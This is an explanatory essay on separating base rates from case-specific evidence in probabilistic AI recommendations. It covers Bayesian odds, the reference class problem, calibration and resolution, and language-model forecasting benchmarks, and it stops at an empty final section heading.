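# Separating base rates from case-specific evidence in AI recommendations

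## What it means for a recommendation to rest on base rates or on the case

Many AI systems that support decisions give their advice as a probability. A hospital model might put a patient's chance of having a disease at 69%, and a credit model might estimate a borrower's chance of default. Each figure combines the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in a stated population, with evidence from the case itself, such as a scan, a blood result or a payment history. The figure does not show how much each contributed, which a person who has to approve or overrule the recommendation may need to know.

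The same probability can combine base rates and case-specific evidence in very different proportions. Suppose two patients are each given a 69% chance of having a disease. Patient A comes from a population where 20% of people have it, and A's test result is 9 times more probable in someone who has the disease than in someone who does not. Patient B comes from a population where only 1% have it, but B's result is about 223 times more probable in someone who has it.

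### The arithmetic

The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of the outcome before a particular piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines it for a positive medical test as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If a test catches 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9.

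Patient A starts at odds of 0.25, and 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. A probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so Patient A's is 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%. Patient B starts at odds of 1 to 99, and 1/99 × 223 is also about 2.25.

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper since declassified, Turing (2015) used counting to show why the prior odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio. His example assumes that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two-thirds of those men die in bed, and that a quarter of all other men do, though he admitted that these figures were probably wrong. Of 60 men, 12 die of heart failure, 8 of them in bed. Of the other 48, 12 die in bed. The odds that a man who died in bed died of heart failure are therefore 8 to 12, a probability of 40%. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by the likelihood ratio, 2/3 divided by 1/4, gives the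 same answer.

Turing's codebreakers had to multiply very many such factors, so they took logarithms and added. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence. Turing's unit for it was the deciban, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm. The statistician I. J. Good (1985), in *Weight of Evidence*, who worked with Turing during the war, judged a deciban to be about the smallest change in evidence that a person can perceive. It multiplies the odds by roughly 5/4. In these units the two patients look like this:

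| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 1% |
| Prior log-odds (decibans) | −6.0 | −20.0 |
| Weight of evidence (decibans) | +9.5 | +23.5 |
| Posterior log-odds (decibans) | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Posterior probability | 69% | 69% |

A recommendation can rest "on the base rate" or "on the case" in the sense that one term of the sum comes from the population and the other from the evidence.

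Percentage points don't work for this split, because the number of points the same evidence adds depends on the starting probability. A likelihood ratio of 9 raises Patient A's probability from 20% to 69%, a gain of 49 points, but it would raise 1% only to 8% and 90% only to 99%, gains of 7 and 9 points. Good made a similar objection to measuring support by the rise in probability, because a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 is very different from a rise from 3/4 to certainty, even though both are rises of a quarter.

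Good also gave a reason to think the logarithm is more than a convenience. Suppose that the weight of a piece of evidence depends only on how probable that evidence is under the hypothesis and under its negation. Suppose too that the final probability depends only on this weight and on the initial probability. It follows that the weight must be a function of the likelihood ratio. Add the requirement that the weights of successive pieces of evidence sum, as weights on a scale do, and only the logarithm is left, up to the choice of unit. Someone who accepts those requirements has no freedom in how to separate the prior from the evidence as a whole. (How to share the evidence out among several features of a case is a harder problem.)

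*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) proposes explaining the outputs of machine-learning models by separating the base rate, or prior, from the evidence in the case. In the paper's example, a fever roughly doubles the odds that a patient has the flu. This fully describes what the fever contributes, and it contains no information about how common the flu is. The paper criticizes many existing explanation methods for leaving out the prior, and criticizes even those that display it for explaining the posterior, which already combines the prior with the evidence.

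### Why an overseer would treat the two patients differently

Suppose a doctor discovers that the test result belongs to someone else. Patient A's probability falls back to 20%, which may still justify a second test, while Patient B's falls back to 1%, which leaves almost no reason to do anything.

Small errors in testing also lower B's probability of being sick far more than A's. If both tests catch 90% of sick people, A's likelihood ratio of 9 means a false-positive rate of 10%, and B's ratio of 223 means a rate of about 0.4%. If swapped samples or misread slides cause one more healthy person in a hundred to test positive, A's probability falls from 69% to 67%, while B's falls to 39%. Evidence as strong as B's depends on mistakes being very rare, so it makes sense to repeat B's test or have someone else read it.

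The sensible check for Patient A is whether the 20% base rate fits the population A comes from. That rate might be right for people a specialist clinic has already selected but badly wrong for a walk-in patient. If A belongs to Patient B's population, where the rate is 1%, the same test result means an 8% chance that A has the condition.

The asymmetry comes from which large errors are plausible, not from the formula, where cutting either the prior odds or the likelihood ratio tenfold has the same effect on both patients. A doctor can judge which errors are plausible only after seeing the two parts separately. Having both parts also lets a doctor adjust the estimate. If the disease rate at the doctor's hospital is 5% and A's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, the doctor can calculate a local probability of 32%, which would be impossible from the 69% alone.

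In principle, likelihood ratios do not depend on how common the disease is, but *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of how doctors reach that diagnosis, reports that in practice they vary with the setting, earlier tests, and patients' age and sex. Figures from the wrong population can therefore distort both the base rate and the likelihood ratio, so the doctor whose hospital has a 5% base rate should treat 32% as an approximation.

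### Three things that go by the name of "prior"

So far the 20% and the 1% have been given. With an AI system, it is often unclear what the starting figure refers to, because people use "prior" for three quantities that can all differ.

The first is the base rate in a real population. Someone can find it by counting, once they have chosen a reference class (the population to count), and that choice is contentious. *Likelihood ratios* gives the example of primary open-angle glaucoma, which affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in south India. A patient of that age at a general eye clinic there has about a 2.5% chance of glaucoma before anyone asks a question. Once the doctor has taken a history, the prior for the next test is different. So a base rate is a prior at the start of a case, but usually not later.

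A base rate stated in the prompt is a sentence that someone typed. It may be accurate, out of date, or true of a different hospital, and in any of these cases the model may or may not use it.

The learned prior is the answer a trained model gives when the case evidence is missing or uninformative. It comes from training and is not guaranteed to match any actual frequency.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) separates the three with a coin-flipping experiment. The researchers gave several small language models 50 differently worded prompts about a coin flip and measured the probability that each model assigned to "heads" as the next word. An ordinary coin lands heads half the time, but every model leaned towards heads. The researchers then added a base rate to the prompt by stating the percentage of flips that come up heads. Models without instruction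 tuning (further training to follow requests) still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, almost regardless of the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better, especially when the prompt stated 0% or 100%, but they still leaned towards heads.

Showing the models example flips worked better than telling them the rate. As few as three flips brought the answers noticeably closer to the true bias, although even a hundred did not close the gap. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models updated on evidence in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of the error came from their priors. It seems that a system can weigh the evidence in a case about right and still give a wrong answer because of a prior that nobody chose. The models had 12 billion parameters or fewer and were far behind current ones, so the experiment is better evidence that the three priors can differ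 than of how much they differ in today's systems.

In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a language model read a short description of a coin and then wrote a prior for the coin's bias as a probability distribution. The model produced a flat distribution when told that there was no information about the coin, and one centred on one half when told that people believed the coin to be fair. These results are only weak evidence about whether a model uses a suitable prior while producing an answer, because writing one out on request is a different task.

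A reader also cannot tell from the output how much a recommendation rests on the base rate and how much on the case. A model would reach a posterior of 69% from a prior of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 43, from 20% and 9, or from 40% and 3.4. If the prompt contained a base rate of 20%, a reader will naturally assume the model used the second pair, but it may have used another.

### What people do with base rates

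A classic experiment suggests that people often handle base rates and case-specific evidence badly even when they have both, which gives us more reason to distinguish the two. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men, Jack, was a careful 45-year-old with no interest in politics and a fondness for carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

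The design works even though nobody knows how strongly a love of mathematical puzzles points to engineering. The likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when their odds are compared. The two groups' odds should therefore differ by a factor of (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44, for every description. If the group with few engineers says 50%, the group with many should say 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

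When participants had no description, they answered correctly, with 30% in one group and 70% in the other. When they read about Dick, a well-liked man of high ability, the median answer in both groups was 50%, although the researchers had written his description to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers. The uninformative description led participants to neglect a base rate they had just shown they could use. A screen full of weakly relevant patient details might have a similar effect on a doctor, but an experiment with students and short character sketches cannot establish that.

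Researchers still dispute how general base-rate neglect is. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated it, and that the literature, including the engineer and lawyer problem, shows people almost always using base rates, to a degree that depends on the task. Kahneman and Tversky's results are consistent with this reading, since the five-point difference was small but statistically significant. "Neglect" is probably best understood as giving base rates too little weight, and in some settings much too little.

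In other settings, people give too little weight to the individual case. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, analysed answers that 48 people gave in 1988 to problems with the same mathematical structure but different stories. Some were about coloured balls drawn from urns, and others were about witnesses to a hit-and-run accident involving a taxi. Participants relied on the witnesses and neglected the base rate in the taxi problems, but they barely responded to extra evidence in the urn problems. After one draw from the urn, their average answer was 38%, which happened to be correct. After three draws, it was 36%, when the correct answer was 88%. Restating the problems as frequencies, a common suggestion for helping people reason about probability, reduced neither bias.

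People also apply base rates that are no longer relevant. In *When Type 2 Processing Misfires*, Ferreira, Soro and colleagues (2022) told participants about a study of 996 women and 4 men in which equal numbers of each were interviewed in the first week. The researchers then asked about Jo, who was interviewed that week. The base rate for Jo is 50/50, but across four experiments participants often used the irrelevant group totals. A doctor makes the same mistake by applying the general prevalence of a disease to a patient whom a specialist has already screened.

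### Two questions

If people can err by ignoring the base rate or by dismissing the evidence about the case, an AI system might help them by reporting the base rate and the strength of that evidence separately. For this to work, the system must be able to report truthfully how much of its output comes from the base rate and how much from the case, and people who receive such a report must make better decisions.

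Several kinds of evidence bear on the first question. Conceptual arguments concern whether a case has a single correct base rate. Mathematical results concern how much a forecaster's track record reveals, and the formulas that divide an output into parts. In experiments on models, researchers have removed or swapped the evidence in a case to see whether the answer changes, tested whether models combine base rates and evidence correctly, and checked models' explanations against their behaviour. Records from hospitals, lenders and courts show what the systems they use disclose in practice.

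The second question needs experiments on how people combine advice with what they already know, and on what changes when they learn the basis of the advice. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues provide an early, mixed hint. They interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who were using a tool that displayed prior log-odds and weights of evidence separately. Most managed to answer questions with it, but some struggled with the idea of a prior class probability, even though they built models for a living.

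## The reference class problem

Patient A's 69% started from a base rate of 20%, which someone has to get by choosing a population and counting the sick people in it. Suppose that A is 64 and that a family doctor has sent A to a specialist clinic. Suppose also that the disease affects 1% of adults in the region, 4% of adults over 60, 8% of patients at the clinic, and 20% of clinic patients over 60 (these figures are invented). All four rates are accurate and A belongs to all four groups, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine which rate to use as A's chance of being ill before the test.

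Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, traces the reference class problem to early frequentists such as the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who asked how likely a 50-year-old, John Smith, was to live to 61. The answer depends on which people we count as similar to Smith, and we could compare them on a great many properties.

Courts have faced the same question. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes the case of Charles Shonubi, a New Jersey toll booth operator caught at John F. Kennedy airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. This was possibly the last of eight smuggling trips, and the sentencing guidelines required an estimate of the total he had carried. A government statistician based an estimate on Nigerian drug smugglers caught at that airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. But Shonubi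 also belonged to other groups, including smugglers caught anywhere, smugglers living in New Jersey and toll booth operators, and each would have produced a different estimate.

### The narrowest class with adequate statistics

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which adequate statistics exist. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) illustrates this rule with an upcoming New York Mets home game in which Dwight Gooden will pitch and Keith Hernandez will bat. Suppose a fan has the team's record in all home games and in those Gooden pitched, but no figures that take Hernandez into account. Under this rule, the fan should use the record for home games Gooden pitched. Patient A's doctor should likewise use the 20% for clinic patients over 60.

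The rule is appealing because a narrower class reflects more of what the doctor knows about A, but a narrower class also contains fewer people. If the 20% comes from ten patients, two of whom had the disease, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56% (a 95% confidence interval). The 4% for adults over 60 might come from tens of thousands of people. Whether the doctor is still better off with the 20% depends on what "adequate" means, which the rule does not define. The narrowest possible class contains only Patient A. Its disease rate is either 0% or 100%, and the doctor would have to know already whether A has the disease to say which.

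*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) illustrates the difficulty with an example in which 70% to 80% of birds chirp, but all anyone knows about magpies is that between 0% and 99% of them do. Preferring the narrower class means replacing a useful range with one that is almost uninformative. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, who built a formal system on Reichenbach's idea, added a sensible exception. His system keeps the wider class's figure if it falls within the narrower class's range, since the two then do not disagree. This exception doesn't settle Patient A's case, because the 4% for adults over 60 and the 8% for clinic patients both fall between 3% and 56% but contradict each other.

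Reichenbach's rule cannot resolve that conflict, because neither class contains the other. Bacchus and colleagues give the similar case of Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Heart disease develops in 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers, but nobody has figures for people with both risk factors. Kyburg's system then gives only the range from 0 to 1, which is uninformative. Bacchus and colleagues object that a person still needs guidance when the evidence conflicts, and that a reasonable answer would combine the two figures.

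Reichenbach's own advice was to go and collect data on the overlap. That is good advice for a research programme, but not much use to a doctor with a patient in the room. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that it is often possible to do better without new data. If a fraction r₁ of one class and a fraction r₂ of the other have the outcome, Thorn's formula for someone in both classes is

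r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

The formula is based on pairing everyone in one class with everyone in the other and keeping only the pairs that match, meaning that both people have the outcome or neither does. Someone who belongs to both classes can be paired with himself, and that pair always matches. The formula gives the share of matching pairs in which both people have the outcome. In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat, where 60% of residents own a car, and on the third floor, where 40% do. The formula gives him a 50% chance of owning one, which seems fair.

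The formula gives a much worse answer for a rare disease. Suppose A's doctor knows the 4% and the 8% but has no figure for the overlap. Both rates are well above the 1% for all adults in the region, so belonging to both classes should be worrying, but the formula gives only 0.4%. It multiplies the odds of the two classes, and each of those already reflects how rare the disease is, so the rarity counts twice. Dividing the product by the odds for all adults removes the extra count and gives 26%, provided that age and referral are independent both among the sick and among the healthy. A doctor can therefore combine overlapping classes, but needs an assumption about how they are related and the rate for a wider class.

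Choosing the narrowest reference class can also mislead. Bacchus and colleagues imagine a jaundiced patient, Eric, and suppose that 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis. The class made up of Eric and every jaundiced patient without hepatitis is narrower than the class of all jaundiced patients, but its hepatitis rate is close to zero. This class is plainly contrived, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes it without also excluding legitimate classes. For example, a rule against classes of the form "either this or that" would exclude a useful class for Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease that occurs in two distinct populations, for which a doctor might have a single combined rate.

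### Other interpretations of probability

The reference class problem most obviously affects frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that frequentism's main rivals face it too.

On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the outcome occurs, so someone has to decide which cases to list. On the logical interpretation, it measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, and "A is over 60" supports the hypothesis of disease to a different degree from "A is a clinic patient". On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce an outcome, but A's situation belongs to many kinds of set-up. On the subjective interpretation, it is someone's degree of belief. If that belief must be constrained by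 observed frequencies, the believer has to choose which ones. If not, the problem disappears, but the interpretation no longer gives any guidance about what to believe. Hájek calls accounts that escape the problem this way "no-theory theories" of probability.

*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the same point about medicine. A doctor who calls a patient's 20% probability a degree of belief still has to explain which facts should constrain that belief.

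Hájek separated a metaphysical version of the problem from an epistemic one. The metaphysical problem is that A seems to have no single probability of being ill, only a separate one for each class. The epistemic problem is that the doctor must act on one of these probabilities and needs a reason to prefer it to the others.

Hájek answers the metaphysical version by treating conditional probabilities as basic. The probability that A is ill given that A is over 60 is one quantity, and the probability given that A is a clinic patient is another. The two don't conflict, just as a town's distances from two different cities don't conflict. This leaves no unconditional probability that A is ill, but Hájek thinks we can do without one. His answer doesn't help with the epistemic version, because the doctor still has to decide which condition to act on.

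Hubert answers the metaphysical version differently. For a process such as a series of coin tosses, the laws of physics determine the frequency that almost all starting conditions would produce, so nobody has to choose a reference class. This may work for coins, but Hubert accepts that the account does not cover all ordinary talk of probability, and nobody can derive a clinic's disease rate from the laws of physics.

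The epistemic version of the problem has practical consequences. Doctors give aspirin to patients at high risk of coronary heart disease but not to those at low risk, and several validated scores estimate that risk. Chang and colleagues describe a study that applied three of these scores to a nationally representative population. The scores use similar risk factors but come from different datasets, so each compares the same patient with a different group of people. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used, even when every score was calculated correctly.

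### Features that can count as population or as evidence

The choice of class also determines which facts count as evidence about the case. If age helps define the class, Patient A's age is already part of the base rate, but if the class is all adults, being 64 is evidence with its own likelihood ratio. The same is true of A's sex, hospital and referral. The table uses the invented rates from above and a likelihood ratio of 9 for the test result among clinic patients over 60.

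| Population | Base rate | Prior log-odds (decibans) | What remains as evidence | Weight of evidence (decibans) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1% | −20.0 | Age, referral, test | +23.5 | 69% |
| Adults over 60 | 4% | −13.8 | Referral, test | +17.3 | 69% |
| Clinic patients | 8% | −10.6 | Age, test | +14.1 | 69% |
| Clinic patients over 60 | 20% | −6.0 | Test | +9.5 | 69% |

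The patient, the facts and the answer are the same in every row. Yet the top row has exactly the numbers of Patient B, whose doctor had good reason to repeat the test, and the bottom row has those of Patient A, whose doctor had more reason to question the base rate. It seems the two patients could have been the same person, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to learn something from the split.

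A company could also describe this recommendation as resting mostly on the individual by starting from all adults, or mostly on the population by starting from the clinic. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay about statistical evidence in court, warns that people can manipulate the statistics when there is no principle for preferring some categories to others. The problem affects patients too. *What should be reported in medical diagnosis and prediction?*, a University of Kent blog post, imagines a woman whose doctor expects her to live for two more years. She can draw no precise conclusion from this until she knows how the doctor arrived at that estimate.

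Moving a feature between the base rate and the case-specific evidence can also obscure a moral question. Chang and colleagues recall an evening at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few members were, so she had apparently used race as her reference class. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so Chang and colleagues conclude that clothing would have been a more appropriate class.

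On that reading, the woman made a statistical mistake that a better reference class would have corrected. But some people object to judging a person by group statistics even when the statistics are accurate and nothing better is available, as Eric Loomis did when a Wisconsin court consulted a risk score before sentencing him. Separating base rates from case evidence does not answer this objection, and a careless label could hide it. Moving race from the "population" column to the "individual" column does not change how the system treats anyone. Even a blood test relies partly on group statistics, since its likelihood ratio comes from the results of other people who took it.

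### Whether the split still means anything

The split between base rates and case-specific evidence is still meaningful, because each row of the table is correct for the population it names. This fits well with Hájek's conditional probabilities, since a base rate always has a condition attached and the mistake is to leave that condition out.

Stating the class does not quite clear up the confusion between Patients A and B, because the top row matches B's numbers even with its class stated. What separates them is where the 23.5 decibans come from. All of B's came from one test, so without it B falls back to 1%. In the top row A's 23.5 decibans come from age, referral and the test together. Losing the test removes 9.5 of them and leaves A at 20%, and the result is the same whichever row the doctor started from. The doctor therefore needs to know which features went into the evidence as well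 as which population supplied the base rate. (Dividing the rest between age and referral is less clear-cut. Age adds 6.2 decibans if the doctor counts it first and 4.6 if the referral comes first.)

Lawyers have argued over whether the problem rules out calculation altogether. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) concedes that reference class problems are everywhere, but denies that this prevents a witness, a judge or a theorist from choosing a class and using it to assess evidence. The choice is an act of judgment, and the article argues that users of such models never needed to pretend otherwise. This seems right for medicine as well, since a doctor can check whether a stated class fits the patient.

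Researchers have also proposed ways to make the choice less arbitrary. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* uses ideas from model selection, the part of statistics concerned with choosing among competing models. Each way of grouping cases is a candidate, and the aim is to fit the data well without adding categories that the data cannot support. Some researchers instead build a class from the people in the records who most resemble the individual, and others use knowledge of how a disease works to decide which features should matter. These methods all narrow the options, but each still requires decisions, such as which features count towards resemblance.

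Large datasets only partly solve the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when a system makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for one individual. Chang and colleagues are more optimistic and propose reconciling two models that disagree by checking both against group frequencies.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of an abstraction, the small selection of facts used to represent the case, and a predictor, which turns the abstraction into a number. For example, Angelina Jolie's doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Presumably they represented her as a woman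 with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. Höltgen thinks she was entitled to call the 87% her own risk, as long as she understood that it was constructed by a method and was not a pre-existing fact about her.

Höltgen also finds a gap in Hájek's solution. Hájek suggested that frequentists could at least state the probability that John Smith lives to 61 given that he is an Englishman of 50 with consumption. But two mortality tables might give different figures for such men, so the condition alone does not determine the probability. This criticism is fair, and it means that a disclosure that names the class should also name the records behind it and their date.

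The problem may not have gone away, however. Different methods can be accurate over different sets of cases, and Höltgen advises picking one that promises accuracy on the sets one cares about. This replaces the question of which class A belongs to with the question of which cases we want to be right about. The new question is easier for a hospital, which can answer that it wants to be right about its own patients, but barely easier for a patient with one decision to make. Höltgen accepts that it would be too much to assume accurate forecasts over a handful of grave choices, such as treatments for breast cancer, and argues only that a method's good record gives some reason to trust it in a single case.

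Höltgen's account fits modern AI systems better than Reichenbach's does. A model that takes in hundreds of measurements may never see the same combination twice, and it need not make predictions by looking up the frequency in any class. The model may then contain no reference class for a hospital to disclose, so the hospital would have to supply one. It could tell the doctor that 20% of last year's clinic patients over 60 had the disease and that A's test result is nine times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. The doctor could check both figures. They would describe A's case accurately, but the model might have reached 69% in some other way.

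## What calibration can and cannot show

A hospital that does not know how its model reached 69% can still check the model's record by finding what share of the patients with forecasts of about 69% had the disease. A model is calibrated if that share matches the forecast at every level, so that about 10% of patients with a 10% forecast are ill, as are about 70% of those with a 70% forecast.

Höltgen uses the decision to carry an umbrella to show why this is useful. Suppose that, for someone, getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. It is then worth carrying one whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, that rule will give a better overall result across the whole record than any other cut-off.

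A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the day in question. If it rains on 20% of days, someone who says 20% every day is perfectly calibrated. Suppose getting wet is a loss of 3 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1, so an umbrella is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 25%. A person who relies on this forecaster never takes one and loses 0.6 a day on average. A second forecaster says 10% on three quarters of days and 50% on the rest, and is also calibrated. A person who relies on the second forecaster loses only 0.35 a day, because that forecaster can identify days when rain is more likely.

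### The parts of the Brier score

The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% has a squared error of 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. If it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who always says 20% scores 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

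In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this as follows. Take all the days with the same forecast probability of rain p, and let q be the share of those days on which it rains. The average squared error on those days is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

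The average of (p − q)² over all days is called the reliability term, although it measures error, and it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The average of q(1 − q) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (q − b)², where b is the base rate. The uncertainty term is b(1 − b), which no forecaster can change. The average of (q − b)² is the resolution, which measures how much the frequency of rain differs between days with different forecasts. The second forecaster's resolution is 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.03, so the score is 0.16 − 0.03 = 0.13.

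| Forecasts when the base rate is 20% | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10% for three quarters of cases, 50% for the rest (calibrated) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 30% and 90% for the same two groups | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0% or 100%, always right | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The forecaster in the third row separates cases as well as the one in the second, but scores worse than someone who knows only the base rate. Anyone with past records can easily fix this by replacing 30% with 10% and 90% with 50%. Such relabelling does not help the forecaster who always says 20%. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) likewise note in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that a simple adjustment can fix an AI system's miscalibration afterwards, but cannot improve how well its scores rank the cases.

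Calibration alone doesn't show that a model used case-specific evidence. Resolution shows that its forecasts contain information that distinguishes cases, but some of that information may be about populations. Suppose a model gives every adult in Patient A's region the disease rate for people of the same age group and referral status, without reading any test results. Its forecasts have resolution across all adults, because clinic patients over 60 are ill more often than other people, but none among clinic patients over 60, who all get the same 20% forecast. A hospital that wants to know whether the model uses test results should measure resolution within that population.

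Resolution is also an average over many cases, so it can't show how the model reached any one forecast. A clinic patient over 60 might get a forecast of 20% because the model found nothing informative, or because a scan multiplied the odds by 9 and a blood test divided them by 9.

### Language models and the base rate

Language models can now beat the base rate when forecasting events, though the margin depends heavily on what information they have. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting market Polymarket, but no news or market prices. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, always stating the share that resolved "yes" would have scored 0.216 (lower is better). Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Of two older Qwen models, the larger roughly matched the base rate and the smaller did worse.

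For Claude Opus on these questions, reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215. The model was fairly well calibrated, but its resolution was only about a sixth of the maximum. Its resolution was higher, at 0.048, on older questions whose outcomes may have been in its training data. The Claude models tended to make their large errors on the same questions, which Li and colleagues attribute to hedging towards a shared base rate. This is plausible, since forecasters who all state the same rate make identical errors. However, the comparison slightly disadvantaged the models, because nobody could have known the exact base rate in advance.

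Earlier results were worse. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Lukas Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another betting market, and mostly did worse than the base rate.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) found in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that searching improved the accuracy of all eight newer models they tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models answered 287 questions as they stood on July 1, 2026, and could search only material published before that date. The best model matched the market's forecasts on the questions that had a market price.

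The best model removed about 31% of the squared error of a forecaster who always says 50%. That is not a measure of resolution, because 50% need not be the base rate. If only 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", always saying 30% would already have removed 16% of the error. The gain from searching is better evidence that the models used the details of each case, since it compares the same model on the same questions. Models that read more pages per question also tended to gain more. (A search can turn up a better base rate too, so not all of the gain need come from the case.)

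The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *ForecastBench* is an ongoing competition in which some questions come with a market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of its scores, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price available to them and none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster could have had good resolution on those questions just by copying the price. So resolution shows that a forecast contains information about the cases, but the forecaster may have taken that information from someone else.

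Alves and Vermeersch asked a small, 2-billion-parameter model to answer mostly reading-comprehension questions and rate its confidence in each answer. About 81% of its answers were correct. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 7 points on average, which tied for the best calibration among eight methods. But its confidence did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones (resolution was 0.012), and its Brier score of 0.15 was barely better than the 0.16 it would have received for always stating the base rate.

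The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was correct. Its average calibration error was much larger, at 22 points, but its resolution was 0.064, about five times that of the stated confidence. Anyone who chose between the two by calibration would have picked the stated confidence, which was much worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The classifier's advantage shrank on unfamiliar datasets, so it may partly have learned to recognize the kinds of hard questions found in its training data.

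*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that reason before answering. Their stated confidence was too high and had low resolution, while a classifier using their internal states was almost perfectly calibrated and had higher resolution. It seems a model's internal states can contain information about a case that its stated confidence does not reflect.

A model can also rank cases well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol predicted whether training data would make a model misbehave. It ranked the cases almost as well as a purpose-built system with the same inputs, but its probabilities were far worse calibrated.

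### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall but wrong about every group. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women at a clinic have a disease, and the clinic sees equal numbers of each. A model that gives every patient a 20% chance of having the disease is calibrated overall, but its forecasts are too low for men and too high for women.

Calibration within groups requires the forecasts to match the frequencies in each group. Among patients given a 20% forecast, 20% of the men and 20% of the women must be ill. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that once a doctor knows the forecast, learning the patient's sex adds no information about whether the patient is ill. The model that always forecasts 20% fails this test, but a model that forecasts 30% for every man and 10% for every woman passes it, even though it uses no information about a patient except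 sex.

Multicalibration extends the requirement to many overlapping groups at once. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) connects it to the reference class problem. A modeller can list many classes for Patient A instead of choosing one, and require the forecasts to be right on average in all of them. In A's region, the forecasts would have to average 4% over people over 60, 8% over clinic patients and 20% over clinic patients over 60. The modeller looks for a listed group where the average is wrong, shifts the forecasts for its members, and repeats. Every correction lowers the Brier score, so the process has to end.

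Multicalibration is therefore a much stricter test of whether a model uses particular facts. If "patients with a positive scan" is one of the groups, a model that ignores the scan will usually fail, because its forecasts for those patients will be too low. But the test covers only the groups on the list, and each must contain enough people for a reliable count.

### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

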